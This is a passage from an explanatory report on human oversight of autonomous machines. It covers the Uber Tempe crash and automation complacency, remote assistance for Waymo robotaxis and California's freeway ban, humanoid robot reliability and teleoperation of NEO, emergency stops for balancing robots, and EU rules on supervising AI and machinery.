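t = (d − v² / 2a) / v.

The term v²/2a is the distance the car needs to stop once the brakes are fully on. Police found in tests that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 metres per second squared.

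The car left a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, about 74 metres from where it hit the woman. Drivers on a curve don't usually look far outside their lane, so the NTSB considered the end of the curve a realistic point for an attentive driver to spot her. The table gives the budget for a hazard 74 metres ahead at three speeds.

| Speed | Distance covered each second | Braking distance | Time to notice and decide |
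|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 11 m | 7 m | 6.0 s |
| 45 mph | 20 m | 22 m | 2.6 s |
| 65 mph | 29 m | 47 m | 0.9 s |

The NTSB's figure for Tempe is lower, at 1.9 seconds. The agency appears to have subtracted the car's stopping time from the time left before impact, which is slightly too strict because a braking car covers less ground each second than one at full speed. By either figure, an attentive operator would probably have had time to prevent the crash, as the NTSB concluded.

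If she had needed 1.5 seconds to notice the woman and press the brake, the car would have stopped after about 53 metres. A five-second glance at a phone beforehand would have increased that to about 153 metres, more than twice the distance available.

Even an attentive supervisor can lose time by waiting to see whether the car will brake by itself. A car that normally slows at a comfortable 0.3 g would start braking from 45 mph about 69 metres before an obstacle, while a person braking as hard as the Volvo could would still stop in time from 22 metres. The car covers the distance between those points in 2.3 seconds, during which the supervisor must realise that it should already be slowing and then brake. Uber expected its operators to step in only if a collision was imminent, not merely because the system had misclassified something, which encouraged them to wait.

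An overseer can avoid this time pressure with many text-only agents. An agent that drafts an email can hold it until someone approves it, and the delay usually does little harm. A car in traffic keeps moving while its overseer thinks, and stopping suddenly can be dangerous. Stopping suddenly can also be dangerous for a walking robot, which may fall.

A software agent without a body may also put its overseer under time pressure if it can act without approval. An agent changing ten database records a second would change 50 during a five-second glance. Someone might restore those records from a backup, but could not undo the leak of a password. Whether the overseer has time to intervene depends on how fast the agent acts and whether people can hold or reverse its actions.

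### Watching a machine that rarely fails

The NTSB found that the crash was probably caused by the operator being distracted by her phone. She spent nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads (34%) looking down toward the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the impact, but its records showed no activity then. A television show had been streaming to her phone throughout the trip.

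The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's test cars had covered it about 50,000 times. In the previous 18 months, those cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, but the test car was the one that struck something in only two of them. Given this record, an operator had little reason to expect a fatal error.

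Still, the glance analysis covers only one trip, so it can't show whether she watched the road more closely in her first week or when she drove the car herself. She may have become complacent as trips passed without trouble, or she may have been willing to watch television at work from the start.

The broader research the NTSB reviewed is stronger evidence for complacency. In fields such as air traffic control and industrial monitoring, people detected failures less reliably when a system rarely failed. The circuit-board inspectors also detected faults less reliably, even though they kept looking. The NTSB concluded that people are "very poor" at watching automation for failures.

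It had also found driver inattention and over-reliance in two crashes of ordinary cars with partial automation, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Culver City, California, in 2018. These cars can steer and keep their distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must watch constantly. Because investigators study such cars after they crash, these cases show that inattention can have serious consequences, but not how common it is among drivers or how quickly it develops.

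Uber could have discovered the problem in Tempe earlier. A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the company's phone rule, and they may have missed others because they checked so few recordings. Nine of the 18 received further training and nine lost their jobs. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

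About five months before the crash, Uber had also started putting one operator in each car instead of two. The second operator had recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber installed a simpler tablet and gave this task to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator removed a safeguard, because that person might have spotted a hazard and their presence reminded the driver to pay attention. It listed Uber's weak supervision of operators and its failure to guard against complacency as contributing causes.

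### What an attention alarm could have changed

After the crash, Uber returned to two operators per car and installed a camera system that sounds an alert and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver has looked away for several seconds. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem, but it was judging their design, not measuring how much they improved attention.

The crash data give an idea of how much such an alarm might have helped. The operator began her last look down about six seconds before the impact. An alarm after two seconds would have left her about 2.7 seconds to find the woman and brake hard enough to stop. An alarm after three seconds would have left 1.7 seconds, and one after four seconds only 0.7.

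She might not have responded fast enough even to the earliest of these. About 19 minutes before the crash, she took control three seconds after the system alerted her that it was handing over. That alert did not warn of a collision, so she might have reacted faster to one that did. Braking too late to prevent the impact could still have reduced its force.

An alarm with a shorter time limit catches more lapses but sounds more often. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times. A three-second alarm would have caught only the seven looks that lasted at least that long and missed the other 16. This calculation understates the benefit if the alarms would have led her to look up sooner on every later trip. But a camera can't detect when a driver is looking at the road without noticing what is there.

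### Remote staff who wait for a request

Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, has nobody behind the wheel on its driverless trips. Its cars can get remote assistance, in which a person at a distance advises the car without driving it continuously. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven companies how they use remote assistance staff.

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its trucks should remain safe even if nobody answers a request, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's reply describes a similar division of work. The car sends a request when it encounters an ambiguous situation, and the request goes to an available human agent from a general pool. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether the car is clean or occupied, while others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle. The agent returns to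 the pool after answering.

Waymo's remote agents give advice, which the car can follow or reject. Waymo described one case in which a car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The company said it had never used remote driving. Specially trained staff can prompt a stopped car to move onto a freeway shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February they had done this only in training.

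Waymo's letter does not describe what agents see on their screens. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, wrote that its staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and can see the car's planned actions. Seeing those plans could help with the problem in Tempe, where the car's movement did not reveal that its predictions were wrong. However, Zoox's staff also give guidance only after the car requests it.

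Remote staff can therefore catch only the errors for which the car requests help. Suppose a car requests help in 60% of the situations it would otherwise mishandle, and the staff's advice resolves 90% of those. Remote assistance then prevents 54% of the errors. Perfect advice would raise the figure only to 60%, because nobody reviews the situations the car mishandles without requesting help. In Tempe, the system did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, far too late to request help from a distant office.

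More agents would not change this unless they also watched cars that had not asked for help. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles that together drove more than four million miles a week. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, and roughly 340 miles driven for every hour an agent is on duty. One agent could plausibly answer occasional questions from 43 cars, but no one could watch that many moving cars closely enough to brake for them.

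The delay also rules out most emergency help. Waymo said that a car typically receives advice within "a matter of seconds" and that the service is not meant for avoiding collisions. A car travelling at 65 mph would cover about 145 metres if an answer took five seconds. Signal transmission time matters much less. The median one-way delay was 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines, a difference of about three metres at that speed.

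When the car has time to wait, remote assistance works more like holding a text agent's action for approval. May Mobility, another of the seven companies, wrote that its staff can approve a vehicle's proposed choices when these fall outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. A car stopped behind a delivery van can wait for approval, although it may block traffic. The company's vehicle can still reject or delay an approved manoeuvre if conditions change.

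The car's ability to reject bad advice protects against a mistaken or poorly informed remote agent. It also means that remote staff don't fully fit the usual idea of an overseer, because they can't overrule the car. They are, however, likely to be paying attention when a request arrives, unlike the person in the Tempe car, who could have taken control at any moment but wasn't watching.

### Waymo's crash record and the freeway ban

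On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo car seemed to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

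The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" because the cars had repeatedly entered work zones where people and equipment were present, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). Similar incidents on 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures, but these evidently did not solve the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

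The company's overall safety record is much better than these events might suggest. Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and estimates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). That amounts to 841 fewer crashes, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). The two figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025.

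A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed far less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

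Driverless cars can have a low average crash rate and still have a serious fault in one setting. The comparisons count crashes, so a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone adds safe miles to the total. A regulator can reasonably restrict freeway driving because of such near misses, before a worker is killed. But the incidents do not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall.

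The crash record and the ban don't show how well remote staff did their job. The cars on Route 101 may never have asked for help, or they may have received bad advice, rejected good advice or acted before an answer arrived. These failures would need different remedies. Better training for remote staff might prevent bad advice, but it wouldn't help a car that doesn't recognise a closed lane and so never asks.

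The safety researcher Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the important question is whether the robotaxi and remote assistant together are acceptably safe. Crash rates are a sensible measure of that, but they don't show how much the assistants contribute. The same low rate could come from excellent software that rarely needs help or from weaker software that people often rescue.

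Telling these apart would require records of how often cars request help, how often the advice changes what they do, and which incidents happened without a request. Waymo gave the senator no figures for the first two and withheld details of incidents involving remote staff as confidential. It did say that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before an agent answers. Waymo treats this as a sign of capable software, but it doesn't show how often the cars resolved those requests correctly.

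## Overseeing humanoid robots at work and at home

Humanoid robots are at a much earlier stage of use than driverless cars. Alex Zhou, who founded the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that buyers installed about 20,000 of them in 2025. Only a few thousand are used for work, and most of the rest are used for entertainment, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Agility Robotics, which has the longest commercial record in the field, earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and had three robots at its main customer. Some companies plan much larger fleets. The logistics company GXO intends to put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots in warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

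Most published figures on humanoid robots measure how often they complete a task, not how well people oversee them. Success rates are still relevant to oversight because they determine how many errors there are to catch.

### Twenty failures in 500 picks

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a new vision-language-action model, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls the company's most capable. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, the model moved the arms and hands of Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid while another Google model tracked the job. The robot picked up loose metal brackets and placed them in the correct containers. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), which describes the project as a proof of concept.

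If each success was one correctly placed bracket, someone watching 500 picks would see about 20 failures, though chance alone would usually make the number vary between about 12 and 29. If a kit needs ten brackets, the chance that all ten are right is 0.96¹⁰, or 66%, so about one kit in three would contain an error unless somebody corrected it.

The watcher would not catch all 20 failures. A dropped bracket is easy to notice, but a bracket in the wrong container looks much like one in the right container. In the circuit-board experiment, people checking after a robot arm found 66% of the defects it had missed, while people working alone found 85% of the same defects. At those rates, the watcher would miss between three and seven of the 20 failures. If the watcher also objected to 2% of the 480 successful picks, the line would stop unnecessarily about ten times.

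A more reliable robot would leave fewer errors but make watching it harder. The table assumes one pick every ten seconds.

| Failure rate | Expected failures in 500 picks | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20 | 4 minutes |
| 1% | 5 | 17 minutes |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 2 hours 47 minutes |

At a 4% failure rate, the person watching the robot has something to do every few minutes, which probably helps them stay alert. If that rate fell to 0.1%, they would often wait all morning for one failure, and their job would start to resemble that of the Uber operator in Tempe. A factory at that stage would probably do better to weigh or photograph each finished kit than to pay someone to watch the robot.

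The 96% figure is also less precise than it looks. 宋 (2026) points out in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that Google did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the pace of the line. If the robot succeeded 48 times in 50 attempts, its true failure rate could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. With 480 successes in 500, the range would be about 3% to 6%. Apptronik's chief executive said performance dropped only slightly when the robots moved to the real production line. That is encouraging, but Apptronik makes the robot and has an interest in reporting good results.

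### Success rates that change with the task and the software

A robot can be reliable at one job and poor at a similar one. Google DeepMind's previous model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. A person who had watched the robot remove a bulb would have little reason to expect it to struggle to put one back.

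General-purpose language models show the same unevenness. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which such models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. A model practised each task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted it in ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of these 100 attempts.

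Hardly any of the individual tasks had a success rate close to that average. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a conveyor cart and walking to a goal. On the other six tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes, or 35%. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put only five dishes in the rack. An overseer who trusted the robot equally with every task would rely on it too little for playing the piano and far too much for loading the dishwasher.

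Robots' success rates also go out of date quickly. The robotics company XDOF tests models on real two-armed robots, with 16 tasks and 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). An overseer who had spent those two months learning where the older model failed would have had to relearn much of it after an update. The arms would look the same, so the robot's appearance wouldn't show that its abilities had changed.

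Robots that run on language models may at least let overseers read the model's plan before the robot acts. Anthropic found that such models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot. That controller could still fail to carry out the plan, for example by dropping a plate, so the overseer would also have to watch the robot move.

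Some models can also check a robot's progress. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports 91.3% accuracy at finding the right moment in a task, such as when to stop pouring coffee, and describes using this ability to verify success and suggest corrections. If a checking model caught 16 of the 20 failed picks, a person would have only four left to find. But the model would have passed those four as successes, and the person might find them hard to spot too.

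### Who is controlling NEO?

The company 1X sells NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid for household chores, at $20,000 for early access or $499 a month by subscription. When NEO encounters a chore it can't do, a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset can operate it and see through its cameras, according to Gadget Review's *This $20,000 Robot Lets Remote Operators Watch You Through Its Eyes*. The employee then does the chore through the robot, unlike Waymo's remote staff, who only advise a car.

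Fortune (2026) reports that in an early test for a Wall Street Journal reporter, operators controlled 1X's NEO robot for every task. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, acknowledged that remote operators would do most of the work at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. In a later account of its technology, 1X said that NEO could generate and carry out its own actions across countless scenarios.

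Householders have some control over what operators can see and do. According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, they can use an app to choose when operators may take over, keep NEO out of certain rooms during remote control and have people's faces blurred. 1X's *Privacy Policy* says users may also have a right to get a copy of their personal information or have it deleted, depending on where they live. These measures protect privacy, but to judge how capable the robot is, a householder also needs to know whether the robot or an operator did the work.

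NEO signals remote operation with lights around its ears, but accounts differ on what the lights mean. Gadget Review says they come on when remote control is active. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* says the ears turn blue when an operator has permission to take over. If an operator has permission for an hour but steers for only ten minutes, a light that shows permission doesn't show when the steering happened. Even a light that tracked control exactly would inform only someone who was looking at it, so a person who was out while the laundry was folded would need a record to know whether the robot or an operator had done it.

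Suppose operators do 80% of a household's chores and succeed at 95% of them, while the robot does the rest on its own and succeeds at half. The household sees a success rate of

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%.

Someone who then left the robot to work alone would expect it to fail about once in seven chores, as it does with an operator's help, but it would fail once in two. People can easily credit the robot with the operator's skill because the same hands do the work whether or not an operator is controlling them. They could also underestimate the robot if a slow connection made an operator clumsy.

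The mix of remote operation and autonomy will probably change over time. Robots often learn a task from hundreds of remotely operated demonstrations, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. A robot may therefore take over a chore that its operators used to do, with little visible sign of the change. This also changes who is responsible for oversight. An operator who is steering the robot is well placed to notice a mistake, but once the robot acts alone, the householder may be the only overseer and may be in another room.

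Advertising can give people the wrong expectations before the robot arrives. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten videos from robot makers. Three were labelled autonomous, one was partly labelled, five were unlabelled, and one had no captions to check. None indicated when a person was steering. The sample is small and a label can be wrong, but people who watch unlabelled videos can't tell whether they are seeing a robot's ability or an operator's. Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, saw a major gap between NEO's skill under remote control and the autonomous robot 1X was promising.

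### Stopping a robot that can fall

An emergency stop can cut the power to a robot arm bolted to the floor while brakes hold its joints. But a two-legged robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so cutting its power may make it fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the button or the person they were trying to protect.

NEO is about 1.7 metres tall and weighs 30 kg. A rigid pole of that height, starting from a lean of five degrees, would take about 1.2 seconds to fall. Its top would hit the floor at roughly √(3gh), or 7 metres per second, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the pole's height. These figures are only a rough guide, because a limp robot would fold at the knees and hips, and NEO's soft covering would cushion the blow. Even so, someone standing beside it would have very little time to move.

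Safety engineers distinguish three ways of stopping a machine. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts power. A category 2 stop brings it to rest but leaves the power on. Existing standards require an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1. For a balancing robot, a category 1 stop could mean kneeling or sitting before the motors switch off.

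This would often be safer, but the robot would keep moving for a second or more after someone pressed the button. It would also need working motors, sensors and balance software, and a fault in one of these might be the reason for stopping it. One solution is to start with a controlled stop and cut the power if the robot fails to reach a stable position in time. People would still need to stay far enough away that the robot wouldn't hit them if it fell.

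Standards bodies have begun to treat these robots as a separate class. The International Organization for Standardization is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, on safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay stable. A study group at the engineering association IEEE has recommended creating shared measures and tests of stability, which would help manufacturers show when a robot can stop without falling. Because the ISO project concerns industrial robots, it would not settle what a stop button should do on a robot used at home.

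The risk of a fall also changes when an overseer should press the button. If letting the robot continue would cause harm H with probability p, and stopping it would cause harm F, stopping is better when

p > F / H.

Stopping a bolted arm might lose a few seconds of production. If that is a thousandth as bad as the accident it could prevent, stopping is justified when the chance of an accident exceeds 0.1%. If stopping a humanoid would make it fall, and the fall would do a tenth as much harm as the accident, the chance has to exceed 10%. The overseer therefore has good reason to use a higher decision criterion (c), even if the robot's presence puts no social pressure on them. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people wait longer to stop a robot that might fall. Designers could lower the threshold by making the stop gentler, which may improve oversight more than urging people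 to act sooner.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can understand the systems' abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret their output and decide to disregard it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias and to bring the system to "a halt in a safe state". A button that simply cuts the power might not do this on a balancing robot.

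As adopted in 2024, the Act treats AI in machinery as high-risk when the AI is a safety component or is itself the regulated product, and the law also requires an outside assessment. Having a body is therefore not enough to make a humanoid high-risk. A model that decides whether the robot stops for a person could qualify, but one that only chooses brackets might not if a separate conventional system keeps people safe. In that case, putting a bracket in the wrong container would be a quality problem for the factory, and the human oversight requirements in Article 14 would not apply.

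Under the Act, rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, were originally to start in August 2026, and rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, including machinery, in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. Legislators took up the proposal in 2026 and debated leaving machinery mainly to its own regulation, so the 2024 text is no longer reliable on dates or coverage.

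The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, sets more specific rules for supervision. It defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery that can carry out its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. A humanoid that walks between workstations seems to fit this definition. Such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely receive information and stop the machine, restart it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor may do these things only when they can see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or through a device such as a camera. The machine must not run when the supervisory function is off.

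The regulation also requires the supervisor to have a full and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and to receive alerts about dangerous situations. As with remote assistance for cars, the alerts depend on the machine detecting the danger, so a robot that fails to detect a person can't warn the supervisor. A complete view could help, but only if the supervisor is watching. These duties are also mainly about preventing injury, so a supervisor could meet all of them and still miss mistakes in the robot's work, such as misplaced brackets.

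Neither law ensures that people know when NEO is acting by itself and when a human is steering it. The AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but not when a human is steering the robot. Data protection law may require a company to explain who can see inside a home, but that explanation need not cover which chores the robot did by itself.

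Making people aware of automation bias may not change much either. A mild warning had no effect in Kunar and Watson's cancer-detection experiments, and a line in a robot's manual would be a similar warning.

### Design changes and the evidence for them

Making a robot look plainer may not discourage undue deference, since it made little difference to how much people obeyed the robot in the radar task or took its advice in the simulated drone strikes. Whether a plainer robot helps people catch its errors is untested. Removing the head could make oversight worse, because a solid head helped people judge where the robot Ryan was looking. Putting the cameras where people expect the robot's eyes to be might help more, by keeping its face from misleading them about what it can see.

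The evidence for showing uncertainty is better, although most of it comes from software. Heatmaps helped Siemens workers catch a program's errors but made radiologists worse at catching such errors, so the benefit probably depends on the task and on how well the display indicates errors. The expressive movements that Kwon and colleagues designed for robots work only if the robot detects that it is stuck.

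A factory robot could light a lamp whenever it was unsure of a pick. Suppose it lit the lamp on 30 of 500 picks, including 15 of the 20 failures. A person could check those 30 carefully and find most of the failures with little work. The other five would be among the 470 unflagged picks, which people might stop checking. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a lamp reduces the total number of errors people miss when overseeing a physical robot.

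Planting test errors would directly measure how often an overseer notices mistakes. Airport security already tests screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. In a factory, a supervisor could secretly put a wrong bracket in a few containers and record whether the overseer noticed. Five planted errors in each of ten shifts would give 50 tests. If the overseer caught 40, their true detection rate would probably be between 67% and 89%. Fifty tests would therefore be enough to reveal a serious lapse, but not a small decline.

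Planted errors may also keep people alert by making errors more common, but their effect on people overseeing robots is untested. The errors would have to resemble the robot's real ones, and before any reached a car, someone would have to remove those the overseer missed. The supervisor would also have to count false alarms. A factory can plant a wrong bracket, but it should not test overseers with dangerous faults, such as a robot swinging at a worker.

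Employers could also have one person work beside a robot and another audit its logs. A worker who has spent weeks with a robot may trust it because it is familiar, and may hesitate to report faults that slow the line. An auditor elsewhere would have neither problem. If the worker caught two-thirds of the 20 failed picks and the auditor independently caught two-thirds of the rest, they would miss only about two. The real number would probably be higher, because some errors are hard for anyone to see.

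No experiment has tested this arrangement with a robot, and some evidence suggests that a second person can become complacent too. Hiding the first checker's results might prevent this, as in the simulated chemical plant that Cymek described, so an auditor should probably judge a sample of the robot's work before seeing the worker's verdicts. Someone also has to do the audit, which can be neglected even when the evidence is available. Uber had recordings of its operator looking away from the road but rarely reviewed them.

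An auditor can't replace the person beside the robot, who may have to stop it within a second. An auditor also can't judge a robot's competence from logs that record only whether it finished a task. For a machine like NEO, the logs would also have to record who was in control, which software version was running and whether anyone stepped in.
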